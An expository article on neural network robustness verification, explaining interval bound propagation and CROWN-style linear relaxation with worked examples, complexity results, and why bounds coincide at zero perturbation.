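# When neural network verification bounds are tight or exact, and what follows for certified predictions

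## How bound propagation certifies a prediction

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about a neural network's outputs for every input in a given set. Bound propagation, one of its basic tools, passes the whole set through the network layer by layer and returns a lower and an upper limit on each output. If the network's decision stays the same even for the least favourable values within those limits, it has a certificate, a mathematical proof that the decision holds for every input in the set.

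Most of this work concerns robustness, meaning that a small change to an input should not change the answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) explains why the field settled on this property. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small routine correctly computed factorials, which was possible because factorials have a mathematical definition. An image classifier can't be proved correct in the same way because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Robustness, however, is easy to define mathematically, and networks often lack it. For example, light vandalism to a stop sign can make a vehicle's vision system miss it.

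An alternative to a proof is an attack, an optimisation routine that searches for a small change to the input that alters the prediction. A successful attack shows that such a change exists, but a failed one is only weak evidence that none does. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A standard gradient-based attack on a handwritten "eight" ran for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the worst image the attack found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found another image, within the same limit on pixel changes, that the network classified as a two.

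### The question a certificate settles

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel values, and computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The network alternates between affine layers and activation layers. An affine layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. An activation layer applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number separately. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

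The set of inputs is usually a box centred on x, in which each coordinate can move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius. This box is also called the ℓ∞ ball, because the ℓ∞ norm measures the largest absolute change in any coordinate. For an image with 256 brightness levels, ε = 8/255 lets all pixels shift at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction. Even a small photograph has far too many such variants to test one by one.

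Certifying the prediction on that box requires showing that the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of its strongest rival, is positive everywhere in the box. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) express this as a minimisation problem, which is to find the smallest score difference in the box for each rival class. If that minimum is positive for every rival, the prediction is the same throughout the box. If it is negative for some rival, that rival wins on at least one input in the box.

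A network with two inputs is enough to see all of this at work. Let

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2),

and let the decision be "positive" whenever y is above 1.4. With a single output and a threshold, the margin is just y - 1.4. On the input (1, 0) both ReLUs return 1, so y = 2 and the margin is 0.6. Now set ε = 0.1, so that x1 can lie anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and x2 anywhere from -0.1 to 0.1. Does y stay above 1.4 on the whole box?

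This example is small enough to check by hand. Throughout the box, x1 is larger than the absolute value of x2, so both ReLUs have positive inputs and pass them on unchanged. Their sum is then (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) = 2·x1, which ranges from 1.8 to 2.2. The decision is therefore safe, with a worst-case margin of 0.4. A method for verifying networks with thousands of neurons can't rely on this kind of shortcut.

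### Why exact answers are expensive

A verifier is sound if its computed bounds contain every output the network can give on the input set, so it never certifies a prediction that changes for some input in the set. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every property correctly, so a counterexample exists whenever it rejects a prediction.

Soundness takes little computation, but completeness can take far more because each ReLU has two linear pieces. If we fix whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, every ReLU becomes either the identity or zero, and the whole network becomes an affine function. Minimising the margin over the part of the box where those signs hold is then a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. However, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that n ReLUs can produce up to 2^n linear sub-problems.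 It tests a solver called Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Reluplex avoids most of the cases by setting the ReLU constraints aside and returning to them only when it must. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Reluplex can still take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input to a network of about that size.

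Better engineering helps, but there is a limit to what it can do. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network's classification stays the same on an ℓ∞ ball is coNP-complete. A problem belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. That half of the result is the case split run backwards: to show that a network is not robust, list the state of every ReLU, name the rival class that wins, and let a linear program confirm that some input in the box fits the description. For the hardness half, Wurm starts from a logical formula with n clauses and builds a ReLU network whose output can reach n if the formula has a solution, and can't exceed n - 1 if it has none. A chain of reductions then carries the difficulty over to classification robustness. A verifier that always answered in polynomial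 time would therefore prove P = NP, which hardly anyone expects. (Older papers often call verification NP-complete. They mean the mirror-image problem of finding a counterexample.)

Restricting the networks does not help much either. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verification is already coNP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output, for any input set that contains an open region. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLU layer rather than the shape of the input set. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks only four neurons wide.

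Li and colleagues report that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee any constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. This rules out, for example, a fast method that always certifies half of the true safe radius.

These results all describe the worst case, and individual networks can be much easier to verify. Salman and colleagues cite exact verification of medium-sized networks that was fast when the networks had been trained for it and much slower when they had been trained normally. A practical method still has to return something useful when the exact answer is out of reach. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the resulting choice between complete and incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier can take exponential time in the worst case and uses branch and bound,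 which splits the problem into cases until quickly computed bounds settle each one. An incomplete verifier replaces the problem with a relaxation, an easier problem whose set of possible outputs contains all the real ones, so whatever holds for the whole set also holds for the real outputs.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one interval for each neuron and ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Gowal and colleagues give its two rules in full.

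For an affine layer, describe the incoming box by its centre c and its radius r, where r lists half the width of each interval. The outgoing box then has

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. To see why, write each input as its centre plus a deviation of at most r_j in either direction. The i-th output then deviates from its own centre by the sum of W_ij times the j-th deviation. That sum is largest when every deviation is at full size and has the same sign as its weight, and its value is then the sum of |W_ij|·r_j.

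For an activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, the output bounds are the function's values at the two ends of the input interval. ReLU, for example, maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. Because the function preserves order, every input in the original interval has an output in the new one.

The bounds are sound by induction over the layers. The starting box is defined to contain every allowed input, and if the box before a layer contains every value the neurons there can take, so does the box after it. Computing all the boxes takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

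On the example network, the input box has centre (1, 0) and radius (0.1, 0.1). The first affine layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 - x2, so both hidden neurons have centre 1. Both have radius 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, because the radius is computed with the absolute values of the weights. Each neuron's interval is therefore [0.8, 1.2], which ReLU does not change because it is entirely positive. The output layer adds the two neurons, giving centre 2 and radius 0.4, so IBP returns [1.6, 2.4].

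The true range is [1.8, 2.2], so the IBP interval is sound but twice as wide as it needs to be. An output of 1.6 would require both hidden neurons to equal 0.8 on the same input. This is impossible because the first neuron equals 0.8 only when x2 = -0.1, and the second only when x2 = +0.1. Each neuron's interval is exact on its own. The error enters at the addition, because IBP does not track that the two neurons share an input.

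The same kind of error can occur in the last step, when a classifier's scores are subtracted to get a margin. Suppose two scores both depend on one hidden value h between 1 and 2, with the predicted class scoring 2h and its rival h. Bounding the scores separately puts the first in [2, 4] and the second in [1, 2], so the guaranteed difference is 2 - 2 = 0 and the proof fails. But the actual difference is h, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss by merging the subtraction into the last affine layer, so that the final step bounds the margin directly.

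### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation addresses the error in the example by carrying formulas through the network, where IBP carries only numbers. It bounds each neuron by linear functions of earlier neurons, and ultimately of the input, so shared inputs may cancel. Two groups separately developed the best-known version. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) presented it as CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The other group's method, DeepPoly, is mathematically identical to CROWN, according to Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*.

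Affine layers need no approximation at all, because a linear function of a linear function is linear. Everything depends on the ReLUs. Let v be a ReLU's input, and suppose that v is known to lie in [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns v exactly. If u is at most 0, it returns exactly 0. Both cases are called stable, and neither costs any accuracy. An unstable neuron has l below 0 and u above 0, so the bend of the ReLU falls inside the interval and no single line matches it. The method then traps the function between two lines:

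λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v - l)/(u - l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, 0 at v = l and u at v = u. Since the ReLU is convex, it never rises above this line between those ends. The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ. For positive v it stays at or below v because λ is at most 1, and for negative v it stays at or below 0 because λ is at least 0.

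When l = -1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75v + 0.75, and its gap from the ReLU is widest at v = 0, where it is 0.75. Any λ in the range gives a sound lower line, but a smaller area between that line and the ReLU is better. The area is λl²/2 + (1 - λ)u²/2, which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 4.5 for λ = 0. Because the area is linear in λ, it is always smallest at λ = 0 or λ = 1, so CROWN picks λ = 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and λ = 0 otherwise.

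An earlier method, Fast-Lin, forced the lower line to have the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared the adaptive choice of slope with Fast-Lin on a seven-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Over 100 images, each with a randomly chosen rival class, the adaptive choice raised the average certified ℓ∞ radius from 0.00134 to 0.00169, a gain of 26%.

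With the lines in place, the method works backwards from the output. Start with the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. To get a lower bound, replace each ReLU that has a positive weight by its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight by its upper line, since a negative weight turns large values into small ones. What remains is a linear expression in the inputs of those ReLUs. The affine layer beneath them turns it, exactly, into a linear expression in the neurons one layer down. Repeat until only the network's input is left:

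margin ≥ a·x + d for every x in the box.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box can be computed directly as a·x0 + d - ε(|a1| + |a2| + ...), where x0 is the centre of the box, because the worst input moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its coefficient. Swapping the roles of the two lines and adding the last term instead of subtracting it gives an upper bound. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues) proves that the procedure stays sound on general computational graphs, including those with branches and skip connections, and applies it to architectures as complicated as Transformers.

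On the example network at ε = 0.1, both ReLUs have inputs in [0.8, 1.2], so both are stable and the method replaces each by its own input. Substituting back gives y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) = 2·x1 + 0·x2. At the centre of the box this is 2, and the correction is 0.1 × (2 + 0) = 0.2, so the bounds are [1.8, 2.2], which is the true range. The x2 terms cancel, which does not happen in IBP. This exact result depends on both neurons being stable. With an unstable neuron, the gap between the lines can loosen the final bounds.

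The lines for each ReLU depend on l and u, so these must be computed first. Zhang and colleagues do this by applying the same backward procedure to every hidden neuron in turn, starting from the first layer. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a routine that needs less computation. A quick IBP pass identifies the stable neurons, backward passes tighten the intervals of the unstable ones, and a last backward pass bounds the margin. Their tool can then tune λ separately for each unstable neuron by gradient descent, a refinement called α-CROWN. Any λ in the allowed range is sound, so the bound is valid whenever the tuning stops. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition.

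CROWN keeps one lower line per neuron, while the triangle relaxation, which Salman and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Ehlers, keeps two. It requires the output to be at least 0, at least v, and at most the chord from before. These three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph on [l, u], so no convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can be tighter. However, simple substitution no longer works. With two lower lines to choose from at each neuron, the number of combined constraints can grow exponentially with depth, as Baader and colleagues note. In practice, the verifier passes all the constraints to a linear-programming solver, which takes polynomial time but far longer than substitution.

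### From bounds to a certificate

If the computed lower bound on the margin is positive, the prediction is certified for every input in the box. A sound lower bound can't exceed the true minimum margin, so that minimum must be positive too.

In the example, IBP gives a lower bound of 1.6 on y, so the margin is at least 0.2. Linear relaxation raises the lower bound on the margin to 0.4. Both margin bounds are positive, so both methods certify the decision at ε = 0.1, even though IBP's bound is looser. Looseness prevents certification only when it lowers the margin bound to zero or below.

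When that happens, an incomplete verifier can't certify the prediction, and the result should be read as "unknown". Li and colleagues give the two possible explanations. Either the prediction changes somewhere in the box, or the bounds are too loose to show that it doesn't. The verifier's output doesn't show which one applies. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, work through a small two-class network that falls under the second explanation. The rival's score stays at least 0.3 below the winner's over the whole input box, so the prediction is robust. But IBP's upper bound on the rival's lead is +0.6, so the certificate fails. Evidence of an attack would be an actual input that changes the prediction, and a failed certificate doesn't provide one.

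A positive bound proves that the network's decision is constant on the box, but not that the decision is correct. The guarantee also weakens as ε shrinks. At ε = 0 the box is a single point and the bounds in common use equal the network's output, so the certificate only restates the prediction.

The certified radius of an input is the largest ε at which the bounds still prove that the decision cannot change. It usually has no formula, because the intervals [l, u] and the lines that depend on them shift as ε grows. Zhang and colleagues find it by binary search, raising ε when the margin bound is positive and lowering it when it isn't. For a whole network, the usual figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a given ε. Some papers instead report the verified error rate, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy.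 Gowal and colleagues obtained a verified error rate of 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, which is a certified accuracy of 32.04%.

Even that figure is affected by some "unknowns". Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, used a relaxation if time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if neither settled it. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the network's accuracy under the worst possible perturbations. Attacks give an upper bound, since each successful one proves that the network can be made to misclassify that image.

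## What it means for the bounds to meet, and why they meet at zero perturbation

At ε = 0.1, linear relaxation put the example network's output in [1.8, 2.2]. No sound method can give a narrower interval, because the output takes every value in that range somewhere in the box. These bounds are "exact" in the sense that they match the true output range, though they are 0.4 apart. At ε = 0, the bounds should be "exact" in a different sense, because they should meet at the network's output, 2.

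### Exact bounds and coincident bounds

Bounds are exact on a region when the lower one equals the smallest output the network gives there and the upper one equals the largest. Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, frame finding these bounds as two optimisation problems, minimising and maximising the network's output over the input box. Their networks are surrogates, fast approximations of slow engineering simulations, and the inputs include material properties that engineers know only to within an interval. The minimum and maximum usually differ in this setting, because uncertainty about a material's stiffness makes its displacement under load uncertain too, so the exact answer is an interval with some width.

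Bounds coincide when the lower one equals the upper one. Suppose the bounds are sound, so that L ≤ f(x) ≤ U for every x in the region, and L = U. Then f(x) = L for every x, so the network is constant on the region. Its true range is the single value L, so the bounds are also exact. For sound bounds, coincidence is therefore a much stronger condition than exactness, since the bounds [1.8, 2.2] are exact but don't coincide.

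Bounds that meet prove that the output is constant over the input region, but a constant network can still get bounds with a gap between them. For example, ReLU(x + 1) - ReLU(x + 1), with a separate neuron for each term, is always 0. For x in [-0.1, 0.1], IBP puts both neurons in [0.9, 1.1] and returns [-0.2, 0.2] for the difference. (Linear relaxation cancels the two terms and returns [0, 0].) A gap between the bounds is therefore no evidence that the output varies.

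ReLU networks can have flat regions. If we move the example's input from (1, 0) to (-1, 0) and keep ε = 0.1, both hidden neurons receive values between -1.2 and -0.8. The ReLUs turn these into zero, so IBP returns [0, 0]. This is correct, because the output is 0 on the whole box. The same happens to any output that doesn't depend on the coordinates that the perturbation changes.

If the bounds meet at a positive ε and there is no reason to expect a flat region, the set-up probably contains a mistake. Lightrun's *upper bound and lower bound are always equal* reproduces a bug report about auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation library. The user had set ε = 0.012 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1, and printed the average lower bound and the average upper bound over a layer of features. All twelve lines of output showed matching averages, such as 0.450094610452652 for both. A lower bound can't exceed its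 upper bound, so equal averages mean that essentially every individual pair was equal too. If the output were correct, the features would not have responded to the perturbation at all.

The cause was the order of two lines of code. The user had attached the perturbation to the input and then moved the input to the graphics card, which produced an ordinary array with no perturbation attached. In January 2021 one of the library's developers replied that the user should move the input first and attach the perturbation afterwards. The mistake doesn't cause a crash, because the library still computes correct bounds for a single point. If the user had gone on to certify predictions this way, every prediction without a tie would have received a worthless certificate at ε = 0.012.

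### The proof, layer by layer

IBP is very crude at positive ε, but its bounds meet on a single point because of one property of the individual layers.

Suppose a network applies the functions f1, f2, ..., fK in turn, and let Fk be the rule that takes a box of inputs to layer k and returns a box of outputs. If each rule is exact on single points, meaning that Fk maps the box containing only v to the box containing only fk(v), then at ε = 0 the lower and upper bounds both equal the network's output.

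The proof is by induction over layers. At ε = 0, the box before layer 1 contains only the input x. If the box before layer k contains only the value that an ordinary run of the network would have there, then by the premise, the box after layer k contains only the value that the run has after layer k. The box after layer K therefore contains only the network's output. The same argument works for a network with branches or skip connections, taking its operations in the order the network computes them.

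The step from one layer to the next has a one-line proof that a computer can check. *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) gives it in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The lemma states that if F gives the exact value of f on single points, and G does the same for g, then applying G and then F gives the exact value of the combined function on single points. The proof unfolds the definition and simplifies.

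The argument doesn't use the dependencies between neurons, which IBP discards. At a single point, each neuron has only one possible value, so the only possible combination of values is the one that actually occurs. In the example, both hidden intervals are [1, 1] at ε = 0, and their sum is [2, 2].

All the work is in the premise, then, and it has to hold for every kind of operation in the network.

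**Affine layers.** When the input is a single point v, its centre c is v and its radius r is 0, so IBP gives an output centre Wc + b equal to Wv + b and an output radius |W|r of zero. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, write the same rule using the ends l and u of each interval. They split W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻, which gives a lower bound of W⁺l + W⁻u + b. When l = u = v, this becomes (W⁺ + W⁻)v + b = Wv + b, and the upper bound reduces to the same value.

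IBP maps [v, v] through a ReLU to [ReLU(v), ReLU(v)], so the bounds stay equal. Linear relaxation loses accuracy only at unstable neurons, whose input bounds lie on both sides of zero. At ε = 0 each neuron's input is a single number, so no neuron is unstable. Backward substitution therefore ends in a linear expression a·x + d that equals the network's output at x0, and the correction for the size of the box is zero. The relaxation is also exact for a neuron whose input is exactly 0, because replacing its ReLU by either the input or zero gives 0.

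The same induction applies to the intervals [l, u] that linear relaxation uses to construct its bounding lines. At zero perturbation, the first hidden layer's intervals bound an affine function of a single point, so they have zero width. The relaxation of that layer's ReLUs is therefore exact, so the next layer's intervals also have zero width, and so on to the output.

**Smooth activations.** For sigmoid and tanh, IBP again evaluates the function at both ends of the interval and gets the same number twice. Linear relaxation needs more care. One of its lines may be a chord, whose slope is

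(σ(u) - σ(l))/(u - l),

and with l = u this is 0/0. The mean value theorem resolves it. For any interval of positive width, the chord's slope equals the derivative of σ at some point between l and u, and as the interval closes on v that point has to close on v as well. If the derivative is continuous, the limit of the slope is therefore σ'(v), and the chord becomes the tangent. The sigmoid at v = 0 has derivative 0.25, and the chord's slope is already 0.24979 on [-0.1, 0.1] and 0.249998 on [-0.01, 0.01].

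The slope doesn't affect exactness at zero perturbation, because any line through the point (v, σ(v)) has the value σ(v) at v. But a program that computes the slope by division gets an undefined result, so it needs a separate branch for this case, and a careless patch can leave a gap between the bounds at ε = 0.

**Products of two variables.** The attention layers of Transformers multiply one computed quantity by another. If z lies in [zl, zu] and w lies in [wl, wu], interval arithmetic takes the smallest and the largest of the four corner products zl·wl, zl·wu, zu·wl and zu·wu. On single points all four are the same product. Linear relaxation starts from the fact that (z - zl)(w - wl) is never negative, and multiplying this out gives

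zw ≥ zl·w + wl·z - zl·wl.

At a single point, the right-hand side is zw + zw - zw = zw. The upper bound, derived in the same way from (zu - z)(w - wl), also equals zw there. Division is multiplication by a reciprocal, and its bounds are finite as long as the denominator's interval excludes zero. At ε = 0 that interval is a single point, so it contains zero only where the network itself divides by zero.

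### Moore's interval extension

The premise is older than neural network verification. In interval analysis, the branch of mathematics that Ramon Moore developed in the 1960s, a function F on boxes is an interval extension of a function f on points if

F([x, x]) = f(x) for every x,

where the right-hand side stands for the interval that contains only f(x). The name is quite literal, since F extends f from points to boxes and agrees with it wherever both apply. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) uses the definition for single activation functions, and *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) uses it for whole networks. IBP is what Moore called the natural interval extension, which builds F out of exact interval versions of the elementary operations, as Xie and Alanwar explain in *Interval Bound Propagation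 over Unbounded Contexts* (2026). In this vocabulary, a method that is exact at zero for every input is an interval extension of the network.

This property is also useful at positive ε, because it is half of the classical proof that IBP is sound. The other half is inclusion isotonicity, which means that if one input box lies inside another, its output box lies inside the other's output box. Take any point x in a box X. The box [x, x] lies inside X, so F([x, x]) lies inside F(X). Since F([x, x]) is f(x), F(X) contains f(x) for every x in X. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* proves soundness for ReLU networks in this way.

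Bounds that are exact at single points can still be unsound on wider intervals. Brucker and Stell define a rule that evaluates f at the two ends of an interval and returns the interval between the results, and they prove that this is an interval extension of any f. For f(x) = x² on [-1, 1], both ends give 1, so the rule returns [1, 1], although x² takes every value from 0 to 1 there. Sound bounds can't coincide like this when the function varies. A programmer can make the same mistake by reusing the endpoint rule, which is correct for ReLU and sigmoid, for an activation that decreases before it increases, and the bounds at ε = 0 would still be exact.

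CROWN, by contrast, is sound and exact on single points but not inclusion isotonic. Boetius and colleagues show this with a single ReLU. On [-3, 2], the negative side is longer, so CROWN picks the lower line with slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 0. On the smaller interval [-1, 2], it picks slope 1 and gets a worse lower bound of -1. CROWN's soundness therefore follows directly from the inequalities between the ReLU and its bounding lines, not from Moore's argument. CROWN can also certify a prediction at some ε and fail at a smaller one. This is harmless if noticed, because the certificate for the larger box already covers every smaller box with the same centre.

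Whether an interval extension's bounds must meet at zero perturbation depends on the definition, which varies between authors. In the documentation of inari, a library for interval arithmetic, an interval extension only has to give a result that contains the true range. A rule that always returned the whole number line would qualify, and its bounds would never meet. The documentation also uses "natural" for the tightest interval around the true range, whereas Moore uses it for the interval computed operation by operation. For the example network at ε = 0.1, the natural interval extension is [1.8, 2.2] in the library's sense and [1.6, 2.4] in Moore's.

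### What the recovered prediction is good for

A method that is exact at zero gives back the original network as a special case. In regression, where the output is a quantity, the bounds on a precisely known input give one definite value. This is less automatic than it sounds. Faza and colleagues compare IBP and CROWN with a simpler approach, in which an ordinary network takes the lower and upper ends of each input as separate numbers and learns to predict the lower and upper ends of the output. Nothing in that design forces the two predictions to agree when the input ends agree. Nothing even forces them to come out in the right order, so one version adds a penalty during training for pairs that cross. With IBP or CROWN, agreement follows from the rules and the network doesn't have to learn it. (The value is still the surrogate's value, and the physical simulation may give another.)

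In classification, the bounds on every score equal the score itself at ε = 0, so the class with the highest score is clear unless there is a tie. The lower bound on the margin also equals the actual margin, which is positive for every correctly classified input without a tie, so certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. A plot of certified accuracy against ε should therefore start at the network's ordinary accuracy. If it starts lower, something is wrong with the bounds or the code. Xie and Alanwar rely on the same fact when they measure how much margin IBP loses by subtracting the margin bound at ε from the bound at zero, which is the network's actual margin.

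Branch and bound needs exactness at zero for a different reason. Boetius and colleagues use it to compute probabilities, such as how often a hiring network accepts applicants from two different groups. Their algorithm splits the input space into boxes, adds up the probability of the boxes on which the bounds settle the answer, and splits the remaining boxes further. If every input is either a whole number, such as age, or a category, such as gender, and all the ranges are finite, the splitting must end after finitely many steps in boxes that contain a single point. At a single point the two bounds are equal, and their shared value is either at least zero or below it, so the algorithm always gets an answer. If the bounds still differed at ε = 0, the algorithm could reach a box that it can neither decide nor split.

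The most common use is testing. In auto_LiRPA, calling the wrapped model directly returns the ordinary prediction, and calling its `compute_bounds` method returns the lower and upper bounds. When ε is zero, these three numbers should agree up to rounding. Comparing them catches a missing constant, a transposed weight matrix, or a preprocessing step that the verifier skipped.

The test at ε = 0 doesn't catch mistakes that affect only the width of the bounds. If a programmer computes the radius as Wr and forgets the absolute values, the radius is still zero at ε = 0, so the test passes. At ε = 0.1, the example's second hidden neuron, x1 - x2, gets a radius of 0.1 - 0.1 = 0 and the interval [1, 1], although its value on the input (1.1, -0.1) is 1.2. The mistake is harder to notice because the final interval, [1.8, 2.2], happens to be the true range and looks like an improvement on the correct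 IBP result of [1.6, 2.4].

Two more checks are therefore useful at a positive ε. The first is to pass random points from the box through the network and look for any value, including those of hidden neurons, that falls outside its interval. The second is to confirm that the lower and upper bounds differ. The lost perturbation in the auto_LiRPA report would have passed the test at ε = 0 but failed the second check.

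### Every positive margin has a positive certified radius

Exactness at zero also has a consequence for positive ε, provided that the bounds don't jump as soon as the box gets some width.

Let m > 0 be the network's margin on the input x0, and let b(ε) be the computed lower bound on the margin over the box of radius ε. The bound is exact at zero, so b(0) = m. It is also continuous at zero, so there is some positive radius ε* such that b(ε) is within m/2 of m for every ε up to ε*. For these ε, b(ε) is at least m/2 and therefore positive, so the certificate succeeds and the certified radius is at least ε*.

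The proof uses continuity of the bounds only at ε = 0, so it also applies to CROWN, whose bounds can jump at larger ε when a neuron's lower line switches between slope 0 and slope 1.

We still need to show continuity at zero. Boetius and colleagues call a method convergent if the width of its output bounds is zero on a single point and goes to zero as the input box shrinks, and they prove this for both IBP and CROWN. IBP converges on a ReLU network because an affine layer multiplies the largest width by at most the largest row sum of |W|, and a ReLU never increases a width, since ReLU(u) - ReLU(l) is at most u - l. If Λ is the product of the largest row sums over all the layers, an input box of width 2ε produces output bounds at most 2Λε apart, which goes to zero with ε. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* also proves a width bound of this type for other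 activation functions, under an assumption about those functions.

CROWN's lines change with ε, so its widths are awkward to follow directly. Boetius and colleagues instead compare CROWN with a deliberately looser method. At each ReLU, this method returns [0, 0] if u is at most 0, and otherwise passes [l, u] on unchanged, including any negative part that a ReLU could never output. This rule doesn't increase widths either, so its output bounds are also at most 2Λε apart. The researchers prove, by induction backwards through the layers, that CROWN's bounds always lie inside the looser ones. This holds mainly because both of CROWN's lines stay between l and u over the whole interval. The looser bounds meet as ε goes to 0, so CROWN's must too. The proof covers fully connected ReLU networks, and Boetius and colleagues say that similar arguments work for other architectures and activations.

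The bounds still meet at zero perturbation when a neuron sits exactly on the bend of its ReLU at x0. Such a neuron is unstable for any ε that moves its input both ways, but the gap between the upper line and the ReLU is at most u|l|/(u - l), which is never more than a quarter of the interval's width. As ε goes to zero, the interval shrinks to a point and the error the neuron causes disappears.

The argument also gives a lower bound on the certified radius. The output interval contains the true margin m and is at most 2Λε wide, so b(ε) is at least m - 2Λε, which is positive whenever ε is below m/(2Λ). In the example, each hidden neuron has row sum 2 and so does the output, so Λ = 4. With m = 0.6, the certified radius must be at least 0.075. The lower bound IBP computes is 0.6 - 4ε, which is positive for ε below 0.15, so the actual certified radius in this example is twice the guaranteed one.

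Bounds can be exact at zero perturbation without being continuous there. Xie and Alanwar construct an example with a small LSTM, a kind of network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a state forward. Its inputs lie in [-ε, ε], and its true states stay within a set whose size is proportional to ε. At ε = 0, the IBP box for the state is exact and contains only zero. But for every positive ε, the box settles at a width of at least 0.94 as the sequence goes on. So at any positive ε, IBP could not certify a decision that requires the state to stay within 0.4 of zero over sequences of unlimited length.

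This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an endless sequence amounts to a network with infinitely many layers. After any fixed number of steps, the LSTM's box shrinks to zero with ε. But the number of steps before the box reaches half its final width grows only like the logarithm of 1/ε, so dividing ε by ten adds a roughly constant number of steps. Xie and Alanwar also prove that, for a family of sequence models that includes Mamba, the IBP boxes have a radius of at most a constant times ε at every sequence length when ε is small enough. They warn that the constant may be extremely large.

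### How small the radius can be

The theorem guarantees that the radius is positive, but not that it is large enough to be useful. The guaranteed radius m/(2Λ) can be very small because Λ is a product over layers. For example, ten layers with largest row sums of 10 give Λ = 10^10, so a margin of 1 guarantees a radius of only 5 × 10^-11. The radius that a verifier actually finds may be much larger than this worst-case figure, depending on how quickly the bounds widen with ε.

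The certified radius can be far smaller than the true safe radius. Another of Xie and Alanwar's constructions is a linear system that rotates and shrinks its two-number state at each step, then adds an input from [-ε, ε]. The true state never gets further than about 4.7ε from zero. IBP encloses a rotated box in an axis-aligned one at each step, and after t steps its box has radius 2.5ε(1.2^t - 1) in each coordinate. At 100 steps that is about 2 × 10^8 times ε. If the decision is whether the first coordinate stays below 1, IBP certifies a radius of about 5 × 10^-9, while the true safe radius is at least 0.2.

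No single radius works for every input. As an input approaches the point where the network changes its decision, its margin goes to zero, and the certified radius must too, even with a perfect verifier.

For digital images, a certified radius can also be positive but too small to be useful. If each pixel has 256 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 1, two different images must differ by at least 1/255, or about 0.004, in some pixel. A certificate with a smaller radius is correct, but the box it covers contains no other image the file format can store.

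## When the bounds do not meet at zero perturbation

Bounds meet at ε = 0 because each layer's rule returns a single value when it receives a single value. In some methods this does not hold, so the bounds stay apart even on an unperturbed input. The gap between them is called the residual width. Sometimes it is an error that a better method would remove. In other cases it comes from uncertainty about which network is making the prediction, and no method can remove it.

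### Relaxations fixed in advance

CROWN recomputes the interval [l, u] of each ReLU for every new input box, so its lines get closer to the ReLU as the box shrinks. Suppose a verifier instead uses the fixed interval [-1, 3] for the values entering both hidden neurons of the example network. It bounds each ReLU from below by 0 and from above by the chord 0.75v + 0.75. These lines are sound for every input that keeps those values within [-1, 3].

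On the input (1, 0), both neurons receive exactly 1. The lines allow each ReLU output to be anywhere from 0 to 1.5, so the bounds on y are [0, 3], while its actual value is 2. The lower bound on the margin is 0 - 1.4 = -1.4. The verifier therefore can't certify the decision even with no perturbation, even though running the network once would settle it.

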